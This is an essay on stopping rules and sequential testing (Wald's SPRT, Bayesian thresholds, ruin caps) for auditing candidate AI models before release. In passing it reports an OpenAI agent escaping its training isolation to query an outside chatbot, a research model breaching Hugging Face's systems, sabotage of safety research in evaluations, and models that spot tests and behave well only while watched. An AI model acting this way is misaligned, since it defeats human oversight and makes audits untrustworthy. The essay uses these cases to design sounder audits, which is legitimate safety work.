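# Stopping rules for auditing many candidate AI models when one error is catastrophic

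## The choice to accept, discard or keep testing

An audit of an AI model is a series of tests that an evaluator runs before deciding whether to use the model. Each test takes time and money, and no finite number of tests proves a model safe. The evaluator therefore needs a stopping rule, which fixes in advance what pattern of results ends the testing and what decision follows. Mathematicians call the study of such rules optimal stopping. In a textbook example, a house seller gets an offer each day, pays each day to keep advertising, and has to choose which offer to take. Statisticians have a related theory called sequential testing. Its best-known procedure, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), ends a series of observations as soon as the evidence crosses an upper or lower limit.

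AI developers face a harder version of the problem because they usually have several candidates, and one of the possible mistakes may be impossible to undo. A candidate is a trained model, or a version of one, that someone has put forward for a decision.

In the theory, a candidate is dangerous if it would do serious harm in its proposed use and sound otherwise. This is a large simplification, since danger comes in degrees and a model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The evaluator cannot observe directly whether a candidate is dangerous and must rely on test results. A result that counts against the candidate is called a flag, and an unbroken series of tests without a flag is called a clean run. After each result, the evaluator can accept the candidate, discard it, or test it again.

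Sometimes the evaluator can also put a candidate on hold, keeping it locked away without releasing or discarding it. Holding is attractive when a wrong acceptance would be terrible and waiting does little harm. It stops being a separate option once somebody needs the model by a certain date, because a candidate still on hold at that date is no more useful than a discarded one.

### Checkpoints, gates and deadlines

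Real audits rarely concern one finished model. Developers save snapshots during training, called checkpoints, and keep adjusting the safeguards around them, so outside testers may see several versions before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good record of one such audit. SecureBio, which tests models for their usefulness in biological attacks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and received variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block hazardous biology requests, so that the testers could see whether the model would refuse by itself. That variant refused 2.1% of a set of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders.

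SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request in the set, and it released the model on 17 November. In stopping-rule terms, OpenAI discarded the flagged candidate and replaced it with a repaired one. The weakness was in a backup layer, and the variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) has since described a formal sequence of such decisions, with separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. These reviews divide one large acceptance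 decision into several smaller ones with different stakes. During research, the model runs in isolation from the internet. Before internal deployment, staff test it for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replay records of earlier coding work to see how it tends to behave. Once deployed internally, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk.

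OpenAI has also proposed a check during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly treats model evaluations as part of the whole life of a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary.

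The person who tests is often not the person who decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The theory of stopping rules assigns all these roles to one evaluator, who pays for the tests and bears the losses. An outside tester with no veto is in a weaker position than this evaluator.

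Time is the other practical limit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, tabulates the testing periods that developers and testers have made public, mostly from system cards, the developers' safety reports published alongside their models. The testers include METR, an independent evaluator, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

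| Model and release date | Tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, two checkpoints | miclchen |
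| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report | SecureBio |

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU code, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Three working days is less than a sixth of that. The comparison is rough because miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and spot-checked it, many developers publish no durations, and a week of access need not mean a week of work. Even the 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra make the process look slightly better than it was, since SecureBio received the updated launch candidates only on 6 November, a week before its final report.

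A shortage of time affected the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, before a launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model although Apollo had, in effect, neither accepted nor rejected it.

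Outside testers may also get no time to test a model. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute did test some of them at some point, since AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Being granted access doesn't guarantee informative tests either. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack and that only two seemed free to talk to employees.

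A deadline limits the number of tests, so a stopping rule for a real audit has to specify what to decide if time runs out before the evidence is clear.

### Evidence and the two errors

An evaluator can mistakenly accept a dangerous candidate (a false acceptance) or discard a sound one (a false rejection). Testing longer can reduce both errors, but with a fixed amount of testing, a stricter standard for acceptance makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

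Many papers use the terms type I and type II error instead, but what these mean depends on which hypothesis is tested. By convention, a type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "this model is safe", a type I error is a false rejection. If it is "this model is unsafe", and the audit looks for evidence strong enough to overturn it, a type I error is a false acceptance. A guaranteed type I error rate below 5% can therefore limit false rejections in one paper and false acceptances in another. "False positive" is also ambiguous, since a positive result may mean that the audit found a problem or that the model passed.

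To weigh the evidence, the evaluator starts from a prior probability, the chance that the candidate is dangerous before any test of it. The results turn this into a posterior probability, the chance of danger in the light of what the tests showed. The link between the two is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the results are if the candidate is dangerous than if it is sound. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

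posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a test flags a dangerous candidate 10% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time, and that the prior probability of danger is 20%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds of danger from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. A clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, and lowers the probability only to 18.5%. Ten clean tests in a row lower it to about 8.8%. A clean test is much weaker evidence than a flag because the failure is rare even in dangerous candidates, which have about a 35% chance of passing ten tests without a flag.

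Tests can take different forms. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at a leading AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. One such scenario could be one test, and an act of sabotage would be a flag.

An evaluator can try to measure the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on how the tests behave with each kind of candidate. The prior is harder to defend, because nobody has a long record of comparable models with known outcomes, and a model's predecessors can be a poor guide. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, the comparable pre-release versions that SecureBio had tested refused every screening-evasion request with the classifiers off. An evaluator who based the prior on those predecessors would have wrongly expected the new model to do the same.

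### When an error is ruinous

Most errors are recoverable. A company that wrongly discards a decent customer-service model loses some money and trains another, and over many such decisions the gains from good ones offset the losses from bad ones. An error is ruinous if later good decisions cannot make up for the loss. Even a very expensive mistake is recoverable if the evaluator can undo it, or can earn back the loss and continue.

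The clearest example of a catastrophic false acceptance is the irreversible release of a dangerous model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, and the model turns out to give real help to people who want to build a biological weapon. The developer cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

A developer that keeps the model on its own computers is better placed because it can switch the model off. OpenAI's system for its research jobs cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞. But someone first has to notice the problem and give the order. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later,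 but staff stopped the job only after about two and a half hours. Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done. In July, during an internal security test, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release was the main actor in a breach of Hugging Face's systems. A false acceptance can therefore harm outsiders even at a gate well before public release.

False rejection can also be ruinous, though in fewer situations. For example, the operator of a power grid might learn that attackers will soon be able to exploit flaws in its control software. It has a handful of candidate models that might find and repair those flaws in time, but only one is sound. If a single misleading flag leads the evaluator to discard that model, the grid will have no defence when the attack arrives, and it will go down. The error is ruinous because the evaluator has no second chance.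 If the evaluator could reopen the case next week, or if another sound candidate were on its way, the same mistake would only cause a delay.

An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether each error could be reversed. The answer can differ between two gates for the same model, and between two uses of it. The cautious choice also depends on the case, since discarding a model whenever in doubt protects the public in the published-weights example but leads to the grid's failure in the other.

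### The break-even probability

Suppose the evaluator can run no more tests and must accept or discard the candidate. Let p be the posterior probability that the candidate is dangerous, L_FA the loss from a false acceptance and L_FR the loss from a false rejection. Correct decisions carry no loss, so L_FR must include any good the sound model would have done.

Accepting goes wrong with probability p, and its expected loss is p × L_FA. Discarding goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FR. The cost of past tests is the same either way and drops out. Accepting has the lower expected loss when

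p × L_FA < (1 − p) × L_FR,

which rearranges to

p < L_FR / (L_FR + L_FA).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If the errors are equally bad, it is one half. If a false acceptance is 10,000 times worse, the evaluator should accept only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 10,001. If a false rejection is 10,000 times worse, the evaluator should accept unless that probability is above about 99.99%. This last threshold fits the grid operator, provided that a bad repair model would do little damage by itself. If a bad one could also bring down the grid, the threshold moves back towards one half, and either choice may carry a large chance of ruin.

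The formula settles whether to accept or discard a model only when no more tests are possible. While testing can continue, a probability above break-even is no reason to discard the model, because a few tests that take little effort might bring it down. Nor is a probability below break-even a reason to accept the model at once if one more such test could still reveal a disaster.

The formula also needs a finite L_FA. If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and no clean run can bring the probability of danger down to zero when a dangerous candidate always has some chance of passing the next test. An evaluator who accepts candidates at a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger, and regards this as minimising expected loss, is already assuming that a false acceptance is at most 999 times as bad as a false rejection. It is better to state that figure and argue about it than to refuse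 to put a number on ruin, as some people do because of the problem with infinite losses. This argument is weaker against the worry that p is inaccurate. At such low probabilities, an estimate of p can easily be off by a factor of ten, which puts the expected loss from accepting off by the same factor.

### A running example

One set of numbers makes it possible to compare stopping rules on equal terms. The numbers are illustrative, and no real audit supplied them.

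| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 20 |
| Prior probability that a candidate is dangerous | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that one test flags a sound candidate | 1% |
| Chance that one test flags a dangerous candidate | 10% |
| Cost of one test | 1 unit |
| Loss from a false rejection | 1,000 units |
| Loss from a false acceptance | 10,000,000 units |

Each candidate independently has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, so the batch contains four dangerous candidates on average but could contain two or seven. Accepting a dangerous candidate represents the ruinous error, and its loss is set large but finite so that the expected losses exist. Accepting and discarding have equal expected losses when the probability of danger is 1,000 / 10,001,000, or 1 in 10,001. Without any tests, an evaluator would discard every candidate, because discarding has an expected loss of 800 units per candidate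 and accepting has one of 2,000,000. Ten clean tests leave the probability of danger at 8.8%, still almost 900 times the break-even level.

The example also assumes that a candidate stays the same throughout its audit and that its test results are independent once its state is fixed. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Ten variations on one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single test. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which is why Souly and colleagues examined whether, and how readily, their models could distinguish evaluations from real use. A dangerous candidate that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would produce flags no more often than a sound one. The likelihood ratio of a clean test would then be at least 1 instead of 0.91, so no number of clean tests would lower the probability of danger.

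## Stopping by expected cost

While testing can continue, the evaluator needs a way to judge when the evidence is good enough, in addition to the break-even formula. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed the SPRT for this purpose in April 1943. He published it two years later in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's version needs only two tolerated error rates. A later, Bayesian version replaces them with a prior, two losses and a cost per test. This is the expected-value rule, under which the evaluator stops and decides in the way that minimizes the average total loss, including testing costs.

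### Wald's test, step by step

The evaluator keeps a running total of the logarithms of the test results' likelihood ratios. When results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. In the running example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the total by ln 10, or 2.30. A clean test changes the total by ln(0.90 / 0.99), or −0.095, so it takes about 24 clean tests to offset one flag.

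Next come the two limits. Let α be the tolerated chance of discarding a sound candidate and β the tolerated chance of accepting a dangerous one. The evaluator

- discards the candidate once the total reaches ln(1/α) or more,
- accepts it once the total falls to ln β or less,
- and otherwise runs another test.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that these limits keep both error rates within their tolerances. Any series of results that ends in acceptance is at most β times as probable for a dangerous candidate as for a sound one. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that a dangerous candidate's chance of acceptance is at most β. The same argument works for the upper limit.

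Suppose the evaluator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a dangerous candidate and a 5% chance of discarding a sound one. The limit for acceptance is −6.91 and the limit for discarding is 3.00. A candidate with no flags passes after 73 clean tests. If the first 20 tests are clean, the total is −1.91. A flag on the next test raises it to 0.40, and the candidate then needs 77 more clean tests to pass. A candidate with two flags in its first 18 tests is discarded.

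If the evaluator instead fixed the number of tests in advance, meeting the same tolerances would require running 126 tests on every candidate and discarding those with four or more flags. The SPRT needs about 94 tests on average for a sound candidate and about 27 for a dangerous one.

### Why no other test is faster

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that this saving is the best possible. Any other stopping rule whose two error rates are no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many tests on average, whether the candidate is sound or dangerous. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected that another rule could save tests on dangerous candidates by using more on sound ones.

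*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a more intuitive proof for the special case of finding out whether a coin favours heads or tails, when the size of the bias is known and is the same either way. The best rule is to keep tossing until one side leads by a fixed number of tosses. The proof converts any other rule into this one through a series of small changes, without raising the combined cost of errors and tosses by more than a negligible amount.

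The theorem has two conditions. First, both hypotheses must be simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every result. Here a dangerous candidate must be flagged in exactly 10% of tests and a sound one in exactly 1%. A candidate with a flag rate of 4% fits neither hypothesis. Its flags and clean tests almost cancel out, so the total has almost no trend and may end at either limit after a long audit. Second, the results must be independent and follow the same distribution throughout.

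The theorem also compares tests by their actual error rates, which can differ from the tolerated ones. The last result usually pushes the total slightly past the limit, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) attributes the inaccuracy of Wald's approximate limits to this overshoot. In the example, clean tests move the total in tiny steps, so the actual rate of false acceptance is close to the tolerated 1 in 1,000. Flags move it in large jumps, so the actual rate of false rejection is about 2%, below the tolerated 5%.

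### Sequential tests of AI systems

Testers of AI systems use the SPRT mainly to save money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether an updated AI agent performs worse than the previous version. With a fixed sample size, detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, checking 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, the SPRT cut the number of runs by 78%.

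Other recent tools stop when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once the range of plausible values for a model's score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial evaluations, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs while barely changing the scores. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) offers six stopping criteria and reports savings of 80% for users who accept a margin of 2.5 points either way.

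These are good ways to measure a benchmark score, but a precise score may not be enough evidence for a decision. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with no view about a candidate's flag rate. After 68 tests without a flag, a 97% interval for that rate is less than five points wide, yet accepting the candidate would have almost four times the expected loss of discarding it. Pilditch recognises the danger of stopping before a rare event has appeared, and makes the tool more cautious when the measured rate is under 1%, but the width of an interval still doesn't depend on the loss from a wrong decision.

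### From error rates to losses

The SPRT has a similar weakness if the evaluator picks its tolerances by convention. Even a false-acceptance limit of 1 in 1,000 is too loose here. The 73 clean tests that satisfy it leave the probability of danger at about 1 in 4,200, which is above the break-even point of 1 in 10,001. Accepting at that point has an expected loss of about 2,400 units, against 1,000 for discarding.

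Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, assigned losses to both wrong actions and sampling. At every stage, the evaluator compares the expected loss of stopping now with that of running one more test and making the best choices from then on. The evaluator calculates the second quantity by backward induction, which starts from the last possible test and works backwards.

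Suppose that a candidate has passed 82 tests without a flag and one last test is available. Discarding the candidate now has an expected loss of 1,000 units, and accepting it has an expected loss of 1,009. If the last test is clean, the expected loss from accepting falls to 917. If it produces a flag, the evaluator discards the candidate. Averaging over the two results and adding 1 unit for the test gives an expected loss of 919. The test is therefore worth running, because it saves about 81 units compared with discarding now. The evaluator can then use the 919 figure to decide whether the 82nd test was worth running, and so on back to the first.

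In general, let p be the current probability of danger, c the cost of a test, and J(p) the lowest expected loss achievable from here on. Then

J(p) = the smallest of p × L_FA, (1 − p) × L_FR, and c + E[J(p′)],

where p′ is the probability of danger after the next test and E averages over its possible results. The three terms belong to accepting, discarding and testing again. If there is no deadline, a computer can repeat the calculation until J stops changing.

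The solution always consists of two thresholds. On a graph of expected loss against p, the loss from accepting is a straight line that rises from zero at p = 0. The loss from testing again is a concave curve, meaning one that bulges upwards. It starts higher, at c, because the test costs c even when the evaluator already knows the answer. A straight line that starts below such a curve can cross it only once, and accepting is better than testing to the left of that crossing. The same argument from the right-hand side gives a single threshold for discarding.

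*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, uses a thought experiment to prove that the curve is concave. A coin toss decides which of two prior probabilities applies to a candidate. An evaluator who sees the coin can always ignore it, so they can do at least as well as one who does not see it. The average of the losses at the two priors therefore cannot exceed the loss at the average prior, which means the curve is concave.

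The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so two thresholds on the probability of danger are equivalent to two limits on the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian rule is therefore an SPRT, as QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* explains. If there is no deadline, the thresholds stay the same throughout the audit because the remaining decision problem depends only on the current probability of danger. If there is one, the thresholds move toward the break-even probability as the deadline approaches.

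Pabbaraju and colleagues note that the exact thresholds for given losses are usually hard to find, but in the running example a short calculation gives the lower one. Suppose p is already very small. One more test has a 10% chance of flagging a dangerous candidate, and the testing that follows a flag would still let about 9% of the flagged dangerous candidates through, so the test averts an expected loss of roughly 907,000 × p units. The test costs 1 unit. It also has a 1% chance of flagging a sound candidate, which would then need about 33 more tests to bring p back to its earlier value, and this adds an expected 0.33 units. The benefit equals the cost when p is 1.33 / 907,000, or about 1 in 680,000.

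A candidate that is never flagged reaches the lower threshold after 127 tests. This threshold is far below break-even because a test costs so little compared with the disaster it might prevent. The upper threshold is high, at about 98%, because a few more tests cost less than a small chance of discarding a sound model. If the first two tests both raise flags, the probability of danger is 96%, and the evaluator should still continue testing. Under this rule, the expected total cost per candidate is about 160 units, compared with 800 for discarding it untested.

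### When not to test at all

Testing is pointless if the prior already lies beyond a threshold. In the example, the evaluator should immediately discard any candidate whose prior probability of danger is above 98% and accept any whose prior is below 1 in 680,000.

Tests can also cost too much to be worth running. The expected loss from stopping immediately is at most L_FA × L_FR / (L_FA + L_FR), its value at the break-even probability. QuantEcon therefore gives this as a cost per test at which no test is worth running, whatever the prior. It is just under 1,000 units here, but a much lower cost can rule out testing a particular candidate. At 10 units per test, the evaluator should discard without testing a candidate with a 20% prior. The candidate would need about 100 clean tests to become acceptable, and the cost of those tests plus the remaining risk would exceed the 1,000 units lost by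 rejecting a sound model.

A deadline can have the same effect. It takes 83 clean tests to bring a 20% prior probability of danger below break-even. If there is time for only 50, the evaluator will have to discard the candidate whatever the results, so under the basic theory none of the tests is worth running. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for outside testers who get a few days with a model, but their work can still be useful because a flag can show the developer what to repair, a benefit the theory leaves out. Still, when the prior probability of danger is substantial, a short clean audit may not justify accepting the candidate.

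### The price of strictness

A candidate with no flags passes a false-acceptance limit of β after

n = ln(1/β) / ln(0.99 / 0.90)

clean tests, rounded up. Since n depends on the logarithm of β, a limit a thousand times stricter only adds the same number of tests again. The last column below repeats the calculation for a weaker test, one that flags dangerous candidates 2% of the time instead of 10%.

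| Limit on false acceptance | Clean tests needed, 10% flag rate | Clean tests needed, 2% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 681 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 145 | 1,361 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 218 | 2,042 |

An evaluator with informative tests should therefore be reluctant to accept a loose limit. Tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 takes 72 more clean tests per candidate, which cost 72 units in an example where a false acceptance costs ten million. About 48% of sound candidates would pass the 73 tests for the looser limit without a flag, but only 23% would pass the 145 for the stricter one, so the evaluator has to let candidates make up for a flag with further clean tests, as the SPRT does.

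The number of tests needed follows the same logarithmic law with the weaker test, but it is more than nine times as large at every limit. Finding a test that dangerous candidates fail more often would be a better use of effort than repeating a weak one.

### Guessed priors and disputed losses

The most common complaint about the Bayesian rule is that its prior may be a guess, and for AI models it usually is. An evaluator can respond with a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other plausible inputs to see whether the decision changes. The table shows how many clean tests a candidate needs before acceptance when one input changes at a time.

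| Change to the running example | Clean tests before acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Prior probability of danger 1% | 93 |
| Prior probability of danger 50% | 141 |
| Each test costs 2 units | 120 |
| False acceptance 10 times worse | 151 |
| False acceptance 100 times worse | 175 |

Two people who put the prior at 1% and 50% differ by only 48 tests on when to stop, because the prior, like the loss, affects the number of tests logarithmically. Running 141 tests would satisfy both. This works less well when testing is slow or a deadline is near, because the evaluator might not be able to run the extra 48.

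Using Wald's original version, which has no explicit prior, doesn't really avoid the problem. QuantEcon points out that Wald and Wolfowitz's proof relies on every SPRT being the best Bayesian rule for some choice of losses and test cost. A customary error limit therefore still implies a view of how bad the errors are.

Another objection is that some losses can't be credibly quantified. Medical statisticians have argued this point for decades over a model by Francis Anscombe, which chooses when to end a trial of two treatments so that patients inside and outside it do as well as possible overall. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2018) reports the common criticism that the model gives too little weight to ethics. Later researchers responded by adding ethical costs to it. That helps only if ethical concerns can be traded against other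 losses, so it doesn't answer someone who believes that certain risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

An evaluator of AI models often doesn't need an exact figure for the loss from a false acceptance. In the table, raising that loss from ten million units to a billion adds 48 clean tests to the number required. Anyone who agrees with the other assumptions and puts the loss in that range should accept a candidate that has passed 175 tests without a flag.

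### Losses without a limit

The argument from sensitivity analysis fails if the loss has no upper limit. If a false acceptance has an infinite loss, the evaluator must discard every candidate untested. If a false rejection does too, both choices have an infinite expected loss and the rule gives no answer. *Applications. Markov Models* describes a related problem in selling a house. When the offers have no finite variance, some selling rules have an undefined expected payoff. The chapter leaves open whether a fixed sum of money is preferable to such a gamble, and assumes conditions that rule these cases out.

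Losses that are finite but enormous cause a different problem. With a loss of 10^30 units and everything else unchanged, the evaluator would still test the candidate and accept it after about 680 clean tests, when the calculated probability of danger is around 1 in 10^29. That figure is not credible, because a mistake in the assumed flag rates is far more likely. The decision therefore depends on the least trustworthy part of the calculation.

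The usual reply is to cap the loss. No real release can do infinite damage to the people now alive, and any finite cap gives the rule usable thresholds again. The cap's exact size matters little when tests are informative, since raising it tenfold adds only about 24 clean tests. But a capped rule treats all disasters above the cap as equally bad, so the evaluator has no reason to work harder to prevent the worst of them. People who count the loss of all future generations will also want a much higher cap than those who count only the living, and more testing will not settle that disagreement.

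A ceiling on the loss is still better than an infinite loss, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the tests themselves. Suppose that 1% of dangerous candidates recognise every test and produce flags no more often than sound ones. The probability of danger then never falls below about 0.25%, however long the clean run, and this is 25 times the break-even level. The evaluator could accept a candidate only if the loss from a false acceptance were less than about 400,000 units, and further clean tests would not raise that figure. The size of the loss therefore determines whether the evaluator can accept any candidate, though it made little difference when the tests could catch every dangerous one.

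## Stopping by a limit on the chance of ruin

An evaluator who cannot decide how large a catastrophic loss would be can limit its probability instead. Under the ruin-averse rule, the evaluator first keeps the chance of a ruinous error below a set limit and only then weighs other drawbacks, such as the effort of testing and the loss of sound models that are discarded. People who refuse to assign a value to disaster tend to find this rule more acceptable. It also suits an evaluator who must make many decisions and would not survive one ruinous error.

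### Risk over many releases

Suppose that each of n releases has a chance r of causing ruin if none of the earlier ones did. The chance of getting through all of them is a product:

(1 − r)^n.

If r is 0.1%, the chance of ruin is 9.5% over 100 releases and 63% over 1,000, but an evaluator who judges each release separately considers only the 0.1%.

A high average return can hide a large chance of ruin. If each release has a 0.1% chance of destroying a company and otherwise adds 1% to its value, then after 1,000 releases the average value of such companies is about 7,700 times its starting level, but 63% of them no longer exist. The survivors hold all of the value, so a single company ends up with either more than the average or nothing. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, warn more generally that good average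 performance can mask rare outcomes that people would consider ruinous.

Defenders of expected values can count the releases a ruined company will never make as part of the loss from ruin, which corrects the mistake of judging releases one at a time. The average in this example already includes that loss, because a destroyed company is valued at zero forever. Making all 1,000 releases still gives the highest average, so anyone who finds that choice unacceptable is objecting to averaging itself.

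### Dividing up a lifetime limit

Any constant limit on the chance of ruin per release, however small, permits almost certain ruin if releases continue long enough. To keep the lifetime chance of ruin at or below C, the evaluator can choose limits for each release that add up to no more than C. This works even if the risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. Discarded candidates don't count toward this total.

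If the evaluator knows there will be N releases, each can have a limit of C/N. If the number is unknown, the limits have to shrink. One schedule halves the limit each time (C/2, C/4, C/8 and so on). Another, which eventually shrinks more slowly, gives the kth release a limit of C/(k(k + 1)), starting with C/2, C/6 and C/12. Both add up to C over an endless series. The table shows how many clean tests a candidate in the running example needs under each schedule if C is 1%.

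| Release | Equal shares of 100 releases | Slower schedule | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 83 | 41 | 41 |
| 10th | 83 | 84 | 107 |
| 100th | 83 | 131 | 762 |

Under the slower schedule, the limit falls to about 1 in a million by the 100th release, but a candidate can meet it with 131 clean tests, only four more than under the expected-value rule. A schedule that halves the limit at each release soon becomes impractical.

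These figures assume that the tests can catch every dangerous candidate. If some dangerous candidates can detect every test, so that each candidate's probability of being dangerous cannot fall below 0.25% as in the earlier example, the evaluator can release at most four models within a lifetime limit of 1% and would then have to stop for good.

The schedule limits the lifetime chance of ruin only if the evaluator commits to it in advance or somebody else enforces it. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to start again. After 50 releases without a disaster, the evaluator could argue that the old risks are over and that a fresh 1% allowance would keep the chance of future ruin at 1%. This would be true each time, but an evaluator who keeps starting again has no lifetime limit.

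### Four ways to formalize the rule

The table shows several ways researchers have formalized aversion to ruin. Z is the total loss from an audit, except in the top two rows, where it excludes the loss from ruin, which the cap or penalty covers.

| Version | What the evaluator does | Does ordinary backward induction solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Minimize E[Z] while keeping P(ruin) ≤ c | Yes, after replacing the cap with a penalty |
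| Penalty for ruin | Minimize E[Z] + λ × P(ruin) | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | Minimize the average of Z over the worst fraction α of outcomes | Not in general, but it can for a single stopping decision |
| Exponential utility | Minimize (1/a) × ln E[e^(aZ)] | Yes |

**Caps and penalties.** The penalty version comes from *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024), which studies "ruin-averse bandits". The agent maximizes its expected gain minus λ times its chance of ruin. Veroutis and Godin note that a penalty is equivalent to a cap when the agent knows the probabilities. In the running example, a penalty of ten million units gives exactly the expected-value rule.

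A cap and a penalty can therefore lead to the same decisions, but those decisions may differ once circumstances change. If the cost of a test doubles, an evaluator with a fixed penalty accepts a model after seven fewer clean tests, and the probability that the model is dangerous at acceptance rises from about 1 in 720,000 to 1 in 370,000. An evaluator with a fixed cap pays more for testing and accepts the model at the same risk as before.

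A cap on the overall chance of ruin is hard to handle with backward induction because the risk allowed after one set of results depends on the risk taken after others. The evaluator can instead solve the penalty version for several values of λ and choose the smallest that satisfies the cap. A stricter and simpler rule forbids acceptance whenever the current probability of danger is above c. The schedules above use this rule.

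**Conditional value at risk.** This measure averages the losses in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Its formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the level that the loss stays at or below with probability u. If an evaluator accepts a candidate whose probability of danger p is smaller than α, this comes to (p/α) × L_FA. Choosing α = 5% therefore makes a disaster count 20 times as much. In the running example, the break-even probability falls from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, which takes 31 more clean tests. If p is larger than α, the measure equals L_FA whatever p is, so it treats a 10% chance of disaster as no better than a 90% chance. An evaluator should choose α well above the probabilities of ruin that they want to compare.

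Backward induction usually fails here because the worst 5% of outcomes at the start of an audit may not be the worst 5% of those still possible later. The evaluator may then want to abandon the original plan halfway through. Smith and Chapman describe the usual remedy, which is to enlarge the problem to track accumulated costs. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, prove that this is unnecessary when the decision-maker receives a single reward on stopping. One can instead fix a loss level, solve an ordinary stopping problem in which only losses beyond that level count, and then search for the best level. This method suits an audit with a constant cost per test, because the number of tests determines the total cost.

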